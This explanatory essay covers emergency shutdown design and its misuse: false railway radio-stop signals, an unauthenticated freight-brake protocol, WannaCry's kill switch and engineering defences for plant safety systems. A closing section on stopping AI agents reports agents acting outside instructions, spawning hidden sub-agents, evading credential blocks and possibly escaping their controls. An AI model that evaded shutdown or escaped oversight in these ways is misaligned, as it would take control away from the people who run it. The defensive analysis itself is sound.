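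An investigator also has to suspect an attack. Maintenance was under way at the smaller plant that morning, so its managers blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska looked further because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without those attacks, the turbine stoppage would probably still be blamed on a contractor, just as the Saudi trip of June 2017 might still be blamed on a faulty controller if there had been no second trip in August.

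The known cases are therefore a poor sample of attacks on safety systems. A bug exposed Triton, and another apparently caused the Ukrainian relay component to fail. In Poland the attackers wanted to destroy things and made no effort to hide the damage. If a competent group disabled a shutdown system and then waited, there would be no trip or outage to prompt an investigation.

The known cases suggest that unexplained trips deserve more attention than they usually get. Jeffries and colleagues want operators trained to consider an attack when they handle system faults. CERT Polska asks companies to report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed attacks, which goes well beyond what the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires, according to The Record.

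## Attacks that set off or take over an emergency stop

Some attacks do nothing more than cause an unexplained stop. Attacks that trigger an emergency stop usually take less skill than attacks that disable one, such as Triton, because the attacker only has to send a command that the machine already accepts.

### False stop signals on Polish railways

Polish trains have an emergency radio signal called radio-stop, which applies the brakes of every train in range that receives it. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody sent the signal near Szczecin, in the north-west, and stopped more than 20 trains. The trains stopped at about 11:30 p.m. and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, from the Ukrainian transport site CFTS. More false signals followed near Białystok, in the north-east. On 29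 August, false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

After the trains halted, listeners heard the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the radio, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal* (2023). The recordings are weak evidence of a Russian operation, since anyone could have played them. Two men were arrested in Białystok, a 29-year-old police officer and his 24-year-old acquaintance. A court ordered both detained for three months, and the police dismissed the officer, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). Their arrest does not show who stopped the trains at Szczecin, on the other side of the country.

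The network's operator, PKP PLK, records several hundred false signals a year and has long treated them as hooliganism, according to comments in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. Radio-stop can only apply the brakes, according to the same comments, and cannot change a signal, reroute a train or derail one. A security team watching the railway's computers would not notice the misuse, because the signal goes straight from a radio to the locomotive. Some analysts therefore objected to calling the events a cyberattack, according to Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023).

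The system is easy to abuse because it does not check who is sending the signal. It omits this check because a driver who sees another train on the same track may not know its number or which company runs it, and has no time to find out. If trains accepted the signal only from approved radios, the railway would also have to keep every radio and locomotive up to date, and one outdated locomotive might carry on towards the danger.

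### What replaces an open signal

Many European railways now use GSM-R, a digital system based on second-generation mobile phone technology. The network identifies each radio before connecting it, so an outsider cannot simply join. But this makes the trains depend on the network. On 23 June 2026, GSM-R failed across Germany at 10:30 p.m. and every train stopped, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026). Engineers fixed the fault in about 90 minutes, and most services were running again before 1 a.m. There was no evidence of an attack.

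Both disruptions lasted about two and a half hours. The false signal at Szczecin stopped some 20 trains, while the failure of the more secure system stopped trains across a whole country. In Germany, stopping was the safe response because drivers and controllers could no longer reach each other. A network like this makes it rarer for outsiders to trigger false stops, but a single fault can stop far more trains.

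Authentication, or checking that a command comes from someone entitled to send it, also needs upkeep. During a holiday in spring 2026, a student in Taiwan sent a false top-priority alarm on the high-speed railway's radio system, which brought four trains to an emergency stop and disrupted traffic for nearly 50 minutes. The system had several layers of verification, but nobody had changed its security settings in 19 years, according to DCOD's *Trains à Taïwan* (2026), a summary of local press reports. When controllers tried to check the alarm with the caller, he gave incoherent answers and then switched off his radio. Police traced him through connection logs and security cameras. He claimed to have set off the alarm by accident and faces up to ten years in prison.

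### Remote braking of American freight trains

The same weakness exists in a brake control on American freight trains. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, and the driver applies them by letting air out at the front. The drop in pressure then travels back through the cars, but it does not always reach the rear, as in one case the NTSB investigated. As a backup, the locomotive sends a radio message to a device on the last car, which lets air out from that end. In 1992, Congress ordered the government to require these two-way devices, according to the Federal Register (1997).

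In July 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the rear device does not properly check where a command comes from. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The weakness affects every version of the protocol, the rules for these radio messages. CISA knew of no attack that had used it and said it could not be exploited remotely, which here means an attacker would have to be within radio range.

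Researchers had been reporting the problem for years. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, says he found it in 2012 and later learned that somebody had told the Association of American Railroads (AAR) about it in 2005. The other, Eric Reuter, presented it at a hacker conference in 2018. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* recounts this history largely from Smith's posts. TechSpot's *US rail industry still exposed to decade-old hacking threat, experts warn* reports Smith's claim that the AAR wanted proof from a real train but would not authorise the test.

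The AAR did not answer Cybersecurity Dive's questions in 2025, so the public account of its recent position comes mostly from Smith, its critic. Its best-known reply is older. Morris (2016), *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities*, reports that Tom Farmer, then the AAR's assistant vice president for security, said freight railways had never had a "cyber-driven derailment". Farmer was answering broader criticism of the railways' network security, and the absence of past derailments of this kind is weak evidence about attacks.

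Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. He thought this made widespread attacks unlikely without a large presence across the country. Smith says the equipment costs less than $500, works from a long distance and could shut down the entire national railway.

Smith and Butera disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. Smith is persuasive about a single train, and CISA's own advisory rates the complexity of an attack as low. Butera is more persuasive about a nationwide attack, which would need transmitters near much of the country's roughly 140,000 miles of track. The Polish cases show that false signals can disrupt regional traffic without an operation on that scale. Even one sudden stop could matter if it damages the train or delays a military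 shipment. The think tank FDD's brief *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that the armed forces depend on more than 40,000 miles of commercial track.

The weakness has no quick fix. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software update because the weakness is in the protocol, which several manufacturers' devices share. CISA's general advice to use firewalls and keep equipment off the internet does little against a radio signal sent from beside the track. Railways could switch off the radio link, but they would then lose their backup way of braking when a brake pipe is blocked.

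The AAR has chosen a new radio standard instead. Ondas (2025), which helped develop the standard and sells equipment for it, estimates that about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 rear devices need upgrading. Smith expects the first new systems in 2027 at the earliest, and thinks replacing everything could take more than five years and cost over $7 billion. By Ondas's count, that is about $100,000 per device, so his estimate either includes much more than the equipment or is too high. New devices that still accept the old commands, so they can work with older equipment during the changeover, will keep the old weakness.

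### Defending WannaCry's kill switch

In May 2017, a kill switch stopped the WannaCry cyberattack. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Before doing so, each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut itself down if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address, and new copies began to shut down. Defenders then had to keep the address online, because any copy that received no answer would go on to encrypt files.

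He had not known it would have this effect. Researchers often register the unused addresses that malware tries to contact, because the incoming connections help them measure an outbreak. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was therefore bound to register this one.

*WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the security firm that monitored the address, calls the widely reported figure of 200,000 affected systems conservative. By 20 May, 416,989 different internet addresses had contacted the kill switch, according to a post by Hutchins in IBTimes India's *WannaCry kill switch under nonstop botnet attack by hackers attempting reignite ransomware*. This is only a rough guide to the number of computers, because many can share one internet address and one computer can use several. The figure counts computers on which the worm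 ran and then stopped, not those that lost their files.

The switch was not fail-safe, because the worm stopped only if it received an answer. A broken server or a cut connection would have let it carry on. Other hackers soon flooded the address with traffic from hijacked household devices, apparently to make the worm spread again. The traffic peaked at 20 gigabits per second. Hutchins was fairly sure that these hackers had not written WannaCry, according to a news report carried by MacSurfer. He thought the traffic came from copies of Mirai, a program that hijacks such devices and whose source code was already public.

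Knocking the address offline would have let new infections start spreading again. It would not have revived every existing infection, because WannaCry stopped looking for new victims after 24 hours on a computer. Defenders also had more than one address to protect, because modified versions of the worm used others. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the firm registered one of these on 15 May and soon saw about one connection per second. The researcher Matt Suiche registered a third address, and attackers tried to knock that offline as well.

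Defenders could also disable the switch by accident. Companies often block web addresses linked to malware, which is usually a sensible precaution, but here it would have made the outbreak worse by cutting off the response that stopped the worm. A reader made this point in a comment on a summary by Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college. The reader warned that antivirus software or an internet provider could have the same effect.

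WannaCry's kill switch gave people time to install the Microsoft update that fixed the vulnerability the worm exploited. It did not recover encrypted files, and anyone who modified the worm could have removed the kill switch.

### Solar inverters and remote off switches

WannaCry had an off switch that a stranger could take over. Manufacturers can also keep an off switch in products they have already sold. A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by homes and the grid. Many inverters connect to the internet so that their makers can monitor and update them.

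In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message. Deye also supplied hardware and software to Sol-Ark, an American brand. Some of the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor with an interest in the dispute. This suggests that the owners had bought inverters that Deye did not allow dealers to sell in the United States.

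Accounts differ on how many inverters were affected and which ones. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown a message. heise also reported that Sol-Ark's own inverters had stopped. BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November and includes a correction that no Sol-Ark inverters were involved. The reports give good reason to believe that a commercial restriction disabled equipment in people's homes, but they do not establish whether someone at Deye sent a command or the inverters locked themselves after an automatic check.

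There is thinner evidence for a second concern, that hidden radios in Chinese inverters could get around the firewalls utilities usually install to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. According to TechCentral's copy of the report, one source added that similar devices, including cellular radios, had turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

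Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who gave few details and did not say how many inverters the experts had examined, as pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* points out. Reuters called the devices "rogue", by which it meant undisclosed, as Utility Dive explains. An undocumented radio could be there for maintenance, or because the maker uses the same circuit board in several products. The Reuters report does not show that anyone had used the devices to switch off an inverter, or had planned to.

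Later accounts sometimes make the claim sound firmer. Just Security's *Securing Solar* says security experts reported finding the devices in equipment "installed throughout the United States", while Reuters had reported them only in some inverters and batteries.

Solar inverters can be shut down remotely over an ordinary internet connection, without a hidden radio. The danger depends mostly on how many inverters one person can stop at once. Losing one household's solar power makes no difference to the grid, but if one command stopped 200,000 inverters producing 5 kilowatts each, the grid would suddenly lose 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Off switches in AI chips would raise the same questions of who controls the command and how many machines it can reach.

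### Easy to use, easy to misuse

An emergency stop should work for anyone who sees the danger, including someone frightened and in a hurry. The same openness helps an attacker. Each common design has its own weakness:

| Kind of stop | Who can misuse it | How it can fail in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | Anyone who can reach it | Fire, radiation or distance keeps people away |
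| Open radio signal | Anyone in range with a suitable radio | The machine is out of range or there is interference |
| Authenticated signal | Insiders, and outsiders who obtain the credentials | The credentials have expired, or the check takes too long |
| Command through a central network | The network's staff, and anyone who breaks in | The network is down |

Authentication delays an emergency stop. Two trains approaching each other, each travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, close the gap by about 56 metres every second. If a driver needs ten seconds to log in before sending a stop signal, the trains are about 560 metres closer together when it goes out. An automatic check may take a fraction of a second, but it could still reject a genuine command.

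A simple comparison shows when authentication is worth that risk. Suppose it prevents F false stops a year, each costing C, and that there are D real emergencies a year, in each of which it blocks the stop with probability q. If a missed stop costs M, authentication reduces the total harm when

F × C > q × D × M

A hypothetical railway has 300 false stop signals and ten real emergencies a year. The first figure is in line with the "several hundred" in Poland, and the other figures in this example are invented. If authentication prevents 270 of the false signals a year but blocks 1 per cent of the genuine ones, then over ten years it prevents 2,700 false stops and causes one missed stop. It is worth having only if a missed stop does less harm than 2,700 false ones, which is far from certain for a signal that prevents head-on collisions. If authentication blocks only one genuine signal in a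 thousand, the limit rises to 27,000.

The comparison is based on false stops spread evenly over the year, as pranks might be, but an attacker can concentrate them. A railway can keep running with 300 false signals in a year, but 300 in one morning could halt it, perhaps on the day an army needs it. Frequent false stops also do damage over time, because crews who expect most stop signals to be false may restart too soon after a real one.

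Authenticating stop commands also does not prevent stops caused by physical damage. Railway signalling is fail-safe, so damaged equipment stops trains without any command. In September 2026, suspected sabotage at about 30 places in the Netherlands caused signalling failures that disrupted trains across much of the country, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026). Letting signals stay green when their equipment fails would be far more dangerous than the delays.

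## How engineers keep a shutdown out of an attacker's reach

Checking who sent a stop command does not protect against an intruder who has taken over the computers that carry it out. Engineers therefore try to keep at least part of the shutdown system where no network can reach it. Every way of doing this requires the plant's owner to give up something, such as data, cheaper equipment or uninterrupted production.

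### Separate systems and one-way links

A safety controller needs few connections because it has its own sensors and valves. Most of its other connections are for convenience, so that engineers can load programs from their desks, operators can see the safety readings on their normal screens, and manufacturers can diagnose faults remotely. An intruder can use any of these connections. Jeffries and colleagues recommend separating the safety system from the normal controls, and the controls from the office network, so that someone who breaks into an office computer still has two boundaries to cross.

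Separate control and safety systems require two sets of equipment, software and spare parts. In an integrated system, the two share a network, and sometimes the programming software or the controllers. This is cheaper, and operators may understand a disturbance faster when they see everything on one screen. But one stolen password may then let an intruder both cause an emergency and block the response.

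A one-way data link lets readings out of the safety system without letting commands in. Often this is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the safety system's end and only a receiver at the other, so changing the software can't reverse the flow. The receiver can't trigger a resend when data is lost, and nobody can use the link to repair the controller remotely. Technicians have to bring in new programs another way, usually on a laptop or a memory stick. Malware can get in by the same route, as Stuxnet did when it reached computers with no network connection.

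### Buttons, relays and keys

A hardwired button cuts the power to a shutdown valve through its own wires, so it still works if an intruder has altered the controller. If the wires run to the safety controller instead, pressing the button only sends a request to a computer that the intruder may have altered. Someone still has to press a hardwired button, and an intruder can falsify the screens so that operators see no reason to. A gauge that works without the control system lets operators check whether the screens are accurate.

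Automatic trips can also work without software. Jeffries and colleagues say that safety logic built from relays, which are switches moved by an electromagnet, carries less risk of cyberattack. Changing that logic means rewiring the relays, which is inconvenient for the owner and nearly impossible for a distant intruder. But relay contacts can weld shut after long use, so designers put two in series and add a circuit that blocks a restart if one has stuck.

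A physical key on a controller can block new programs, but in the Triton attack the keys had been left in a position that allowed them. If the controller's software only reads the key's position, an attacker who alters that software can bypass the key. Altered software can't bypass a key that breaks the circuit for loading programs.

### Mechanical backups and diverse equipment

*Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) lists common devices that no network can reach. They include relief valves, mechanical trips that stop a machine when it spins too fast, and check valves, which let fluid flow only one way. Engineers invented most of these long before computers.

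Such a backup does far more against an attacker than extra sensors do. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a disabling attack raised the voting group's probability of failure to about 0.011. Adding a relief valve that fails once in a hundred demands, independently of the rest, lowers the overall probability to about 0.0001. That average assumes a disabling attack is unlikely. If an attacker has already disabled the electronics, only the relief valve is left, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

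Relief valves usually discharge to a flare or a tank. To avoid the emissions and save space, some owners instead install a fast electronic system that shuts off the source of pressure. These systems can be very reliable, but a plant that replaces a relief valve with one loses a safeguard that no intruder could reprogram.

The American rule on failed reactor trips requires diverse equipment, which costs more to maintain because staff must learn two systems and stock parts for both. The equipment can also be less diverse than it looks. Two controllers from different makers may contain the same software component, or a contractor may service both from one infected laptop.

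### What the standards require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Its 2016 edition added two security requirements, which Cusimano and Gale (2018) explain in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*. Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and every device connected to it, covering threats, weak points, likelihood and consequences at each stage from design to maintenance. The company must also decide and document what further protection it needs. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

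Neither clause prescribes a particular defence. The standard refers readers to other documents for guidance, but Cusimano and Gale counted 479 pages of these and found no concise instructions. They also warn that a safety integrity level does not make a system immune to attack. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, makes this limit explicit in a standard for safety messages. The standard's compliance tests exclude security on the assumption that the underlying network already provides it. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a similar assumption, that defending the network is enough to protect the safety functions, along with its consequences.

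IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, adds a method. The owner divides the plant's computers into zones, identifies the connections between them, called conduits, and sets a target security level for each. The levels depend on how capable an attacker the zone should withstand. Marszal and McGlone show how the requirements build up for one measure, dividing the network:

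| Security level | Attacker | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual | Separate network segments |
| 2 | Simple means and few resources | Physical separation of the segments |
| 3 | Sophisticated means and moderate resources | Independence from networks outside the control system |
| 4 | Sophisticated means and extensive resources | Isolation of critical networks, both physically and in software |

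The requirements fall into seven categories, and a zone's level is the lowest it achieves in any of them. A zone with level 4 passwords and level 1 network separation is therefore at level 1. The levels are numbered like safety integrity levels but don't correspond to probabilities of failure.

Specialists disagree about whether anyone can estimate how likely an attack is. Marszal and McGlone say the frequency of deliberate acts is impossible to define, so they set the security level by the consequences alone. Cusimano and Gale think an estimate is difficult but possible if analysts consider threats and weak points separately. However, they accept that no database of frequencies exists for cyberattacks and that their scores mainly rank scenarios. The scores can help a company decide what to fix first but can't supply the probability missing from the failure calculation.

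### Assuming the intruder gets in

Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* for the most serious cases. The team using it starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. It first identifies the events the organisation could least withstand, then maps the systems those events depend on. In the third phase, it works out what an attacker would need to know and reach to cause those events. In the fourth, it looks for changes that would prevent them.

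Miller and Freeman (2020), in *CCE Phase 4*, distinguish protections, which make it impossible for a cyberattack to cause the harmful event, from mitigations, which help staff detect an attack, respond to it or recover. Their example of a protection is a separate float switch in a storage tank with a computer-controlled pump. When the liquid gets too high, the switch physically cuts the pump's power, whatever the computer commands. They add that any such change can bring new risks and needs its own review of costs and benefits.

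Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, was disappointed that the published method was not mainly about reducing consequences. He had expected that, if attackers will get in regardless, the method would put more emphasis on limiting the damage they can do. Idaho National Laboratory's own fact sheet, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), partly supports his criticism. It describes the method's fourth phase as removing or disrupting digital attack paths, which sounds like ordinary network security. The float switch, by contrast, leaves the intruder's path to the pump open but stops the intruder from using the pump to overfill the tank.

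Idaho National Laboratory also promotes a broader approach, cyber-informed engineering, for use throughout a system's life. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives engineers questions to consider at each stage and is meant to complement existing security standards.

### Reviewing an overfilled vessel

A process plant's hazard study already lists ways things can go wrong. To produce it, a team goes through the plant section by section, considers deviations such as high pressure or reverse flow, and records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. American rules require hazardous plants to renew the study every five years. Marszal and McGlone propose a security review in which an analyst goes through the finished study and marks each cause and safeguard that an intruder could control through a computer.

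In one example, a pump feeds flammable liquid into a closed vessel, and the control system keeps the level steady by adjusting a valve on the outlet. If the outlet closes while the pump keeps running, the vessel fills up and may burst.

| Item in the hazard study | Type | Depends on a computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Control system closes the outlet valve | Cause | Yes |
| Control system runs the pump too fast | Cause | Yes |
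| Worker leaves a hand-operated outlet valve shut | Cause | No |
| High-level alarm, followed by operator action | Safeguard | Yes |
| Safety controller stops the pump | Safeguard | Yes |

The alarm counts as computer-dependent even though a person responds to it, because an intruder could silence it and freeze the level shown on the screen. For the first two causes, every safeguard depends on a computer, so a cyberattack could burst the vessel. The owner must either set a security level that matches the consequences or add a safeguard that no intruder can reach.

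If engineers add a relief valve large enough for the pump's full flow, the vessel no longer bursts, even if an intruder controls everything else. The verdict changes to "not hackable", so under the method this scenario no longer affects the zone's security level.

The accident at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows why that verdict may be premature. Staff overfilled a distillation tower. The CSB found that the tower was protected from high pressure, but the liquid went to a disposal drum with a stack open to the air, overfilled it and shot out of the top. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The relief valve in the example prevents a burst vessel, but the study needs another entry for where the liquid goes. Miller and Freeman's float switch would help there because it stops the flow into the vessel.

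The review has a second gap. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal tells the analyst to skip any cause an intruder can't produce, which excludes the hand-operated valve. But an intruder could silently disable the alarm and the safety controller, as the Triton group apparently meant to do, leaving the plant without either safeguard when a worker makes an ordinary mistake. A careful analyst would therefore check the safeguards against every serious cause, including those no intruder can produce.

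Mechanical devices can't stop some hazards. Marszal describes a reactor in which the loss of cool hydrogen lets the reaction heat itself at an increasing rate until the vessel and pipes fail. A relief valve can't stop the reaction, and all three existing safeguards depend on computers. Under his example criteria, the plant needs security level 2 if the likely result is one death from fire, which it can achieve. If the likely result is a toxic cloud that kills several people off-site, it needs level 4, which few plants could reach without difficult and expensive changes.

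His solution is to copy the safety function in analogue electronics. A second temperature sensor produces an electric current that rises with the temperature. When the current passes a set value, a relay cuts power to the small valve that controls the shutdown valve, and the shutdown valve closes. An intruder who alters the safety controller can't affect this circuit. However, both circuits depend on the same shutdown valve.

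### Trips, restarts and plants that must keep running

A second circuit that can trip the plant alone roughly doubles the number of spurious trips, as one-out-of-two voting does, and restarting can be dangerous. The Texas City accident happened during a startup, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, and so did the first failed trip at Salem. Testing the extra circuit may require temporarily disabling it or stopping production. For a minor hazard, the added trips and tests could easily do more harm than the attack the circuit guards against.

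Marszal and McGlone say that in a plant with the right mechanical safeguards, an attacker at an operator's station with full access could stop production but could not cause physical damage. That trade-off is acceptable for most chemical plants, but not for an aircraft or a process that needs cooling after it stops. Even with an independent off switch, designers of such systems have to protect whatever must keep running, for example with a cooling tank that drains by gravity.

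### How well plants follow the rules

Neither standard requires companies to publish their assessments, so outsiders often learn about gaps only after an accident or attack. Marszal and McGlone wrote in 2019 that most process plants had done little to secure their control systems beyond having the IT department guard the edge of the network. They gave no figures, and they work for a consultancy that advises on this kind of protection. Their description fits the Saudi plant, which had separated its networks poorly.

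They also argue that mechanical safeguards explain why so few cyberattacks have damaged plants. This is plausible, but another reason may be that few intruders have tried, and the Triton attack failed because of a bug.

Accident investigators have also found neglected mechanical safeguards. At Texas City, 58 relief valves discharged into one drum, which the CSB found was too small. BP had not completed the study needed to check the drum's size, and many other units at the refinery had no up-to-date study of their relief systems.

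The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a safeguard much like Miller and Freeman's float switch. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank there was filling with petrol. It had a gauge for the staff and an independent switch to stop the filling automatically, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators' Competent Authority Strategic Management Group. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, so petrol overflowed and exploded, and the fire burned for five days, according to the trade news service TWinFM. IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, notes in a safety bulletin that tanks had been allowed to run for months without working switches. The switch needed a padlock, which was missing, and nobody on site really understood what it was for.

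A paper review of security at Buncefield would have correctly found that the switch was beyond an intruder's reach. An intruder who tried to overfill the tank would still have succeeded, because the switch was not working.

Two major accidents can't show how common such neglect is. That would take inspection figures like those from Norway's valve tests.

After Buncefield, investigators wanted independent automatic protection against overfilling, and fail-safe sensors certified to the process standard instead of simple switches, according to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*. This is sound advice for ordinary faults, but a more advanced sensor may contain software, and the owner then has to protect it from intruders, which was unnecessary with a plain float switch.

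### What a review on paper can establish

Design analysis works best when it rules out a form of attack. An intruder can't reprogram a relief valve that has no electronics, and engineers can confirm this without attacking the plant. Analysis is also good at finding hazards for which every safeguard depends on a computer. The International Society of Automation (ISA) made that search a step in its 2017 procedure for assessing safety systems.

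Claims about separation are harder to support because they depend on accurate drawings. Cusimano and Gale warn that a plant may have undocumented connections, and they consider questionnaires and interviews inadequate for finding them, so they want assessors to visit the site and trace the actual equipment. They also insist that assessors do nothing that could interrupt or alter the safety system, so even a good assessment does not show how a running plant would behave under attack.

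Engineers can attack a copy of the controller in a laboratory, as researchers did to confirm what Triton could do. This tests the controller's defences against the methods they try, but it doesn't test the plant's own settings, its neglected keys and padlocks, or how its operators respond to false readings.

The hazard study that the review relies on is also limited. Teams usually consider one failure at a time because unrelated faults seldom coincide, but an attacker can cause several at once. A relief valve sized for one blocked outlet may be too small if two pumps are feeding the vessel, and a disposal drum that can take the discharge from one vessel may overflow if several discharge together. Engineers can calculate these combined flows without waiting for an attack, but only if the review includes them.

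## What has to be switched off to stop an AI system

An AI agent's work usually runs on several computers that belong to different organisations, so cutting one cable won't stop it the way a float switch stops a pump.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A program on the company's server reads an invoice and sends the text to an AI model in the developer's data centre. The model returns the next step, such as paying the invoice. The program then logs in to the bank with a credential (a kind of password for software), sends the payment instruction and moves on to the next invoice.

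If this agent starts paying fake invoices, people can stop it at six layers:

| What they switch off | Who controls it | What keeps running | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The company's staff | The agent's other tasks, and any agents it has started | Very little |
| The agent's credentials | The company and the bank | The program, with any other access it has | Other programs that share the credentials |
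| Its network access | The company's IT staff or its cloud provider | The program, on its own server | Anything else on the same connection |
| Its link to the model | The company or the developer | The program, without the model's decisions | Other agents that use the same link |
| The model's inference everywhere | The developer and the cloud firms that host the model | Copies that other people hold | Every customer's use of the model |
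| The data centre's power | The data centre's operator | The same model in other data centres | Every other service in the building |

The company can use the first four within seconds or minutes of deciding to. The last two usually take longer because another organisation has to agree.

### Payments already sent

None of these switches can recall an instruction that has already reached the bank. In a similar example from an opinion piece in Gulf News, a business that has stopped its payment agent still has to find out which payments are complete and which it can cancel, and correct any records the agent changed.

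The faster people act, the fewer payments there are to chase. When OpenAI gets a severe alert about one of its own agents, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If the payment agent sends four instructions a minute, it could send another 120 in that time. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

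The company can also give itself more time. If the bank holds every payment to a new supplier for 24 hours, staff who discover the fraud the same afternoon can cancel them all. This works even if every switch in the table fails, provided the agent cannot change the bank's rule. However, honest new suppliers wait a day longer for their money.

### Stopping one agent

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. The NCSC adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the model.

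In May, the NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most payment agents. They also want people to be able to watch and interrupt an agent as it works, and to approve any action that could do serious harm or is hard to undo.

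Ending the task is the quickest way to stop an AI system and does the least damage to other work. But a typed instruction to stop works only if the model interprets and follows it, and the NCSC warns against relying on written instructions alone. Ending the program from outside is safer because it bypasses the model, much as a hardwired stop button bypasses the safety controller. Even then, some work may continue because, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, agents can start other agents that operators do not always see.

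Blocking a payment agent's credentials stops new payments even if the program is still running. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity so that staff can block one without affecting the rest. If the payment agent shares a login with the payroll program, blocking that login also stops wages, so staff may hesitate to do it.

The bank's system must also check the credentials every time they are used. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical system that checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over one of the agent's components, the agent keeps acting on the old approvals. Blocking an agent in such a system has no effect until the next check.

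Credentials that expire limit the damage when staff hesitate to block an agent or the block fails. If the payment agent's credentials last 15 minutes and staff refuse to renew them, the agent can send at most 60 more payments, and about 30 on average. Expiring credentials work like a dead man's switch, because access ends unless someone or something renews it. They do not help if renewal is automatic and nobody has noticed the fraud.

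Companies already sell tools for this layer. MuleSoft, part of the software firm Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking credentials. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios, but blocking known credentials would not stop the agent from using others it had found elsewhere.

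In another of the agencies' scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to a firm's finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The staff could stop the agent in seconds, but they see no sign that anything is wrong. The attacker would have gained much less if the agent could only prepare payments for a person to release.

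### Cutting the network and the model

The NCSC sets out four levels of network restriction, explained by the technology consultant Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*:

1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs the model.
4. It has no external access, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

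A payment agent needs at least level 2, with the bank on the approved list. The list prevents the agent from sending customer data to a stranger's website, but the agent can still pay a fake invoice. To stop payments, staff have to remove the bank from the list or disconnect the agent completely. The agent may then keep adding payments to a queue and send them all when somebody restores the connection.

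At level 4, the developer has no link to cut, so only the company running the agent can stop it. This setup protects well against an agent that might attack outside systems, but stopping the agent depends entirely on that company noticing the problem and acting.

Cutting the link to the model stops new decisions from reaching the program, but the program keeps running. It may retry the request, switch to another developer's model or follow a default rule. If the rule is to pay all small invoices when the model is unavailable, the program will keep paying small fake ones. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that an agent instead default to stopping and referring the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain.

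Where staff cut the link between an agent and its model also matters. The NCSC advises running agents and models on separate computers, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If staff cut the link on a separate machine, an agent that has taken over its own server cannot simply restore the connection.

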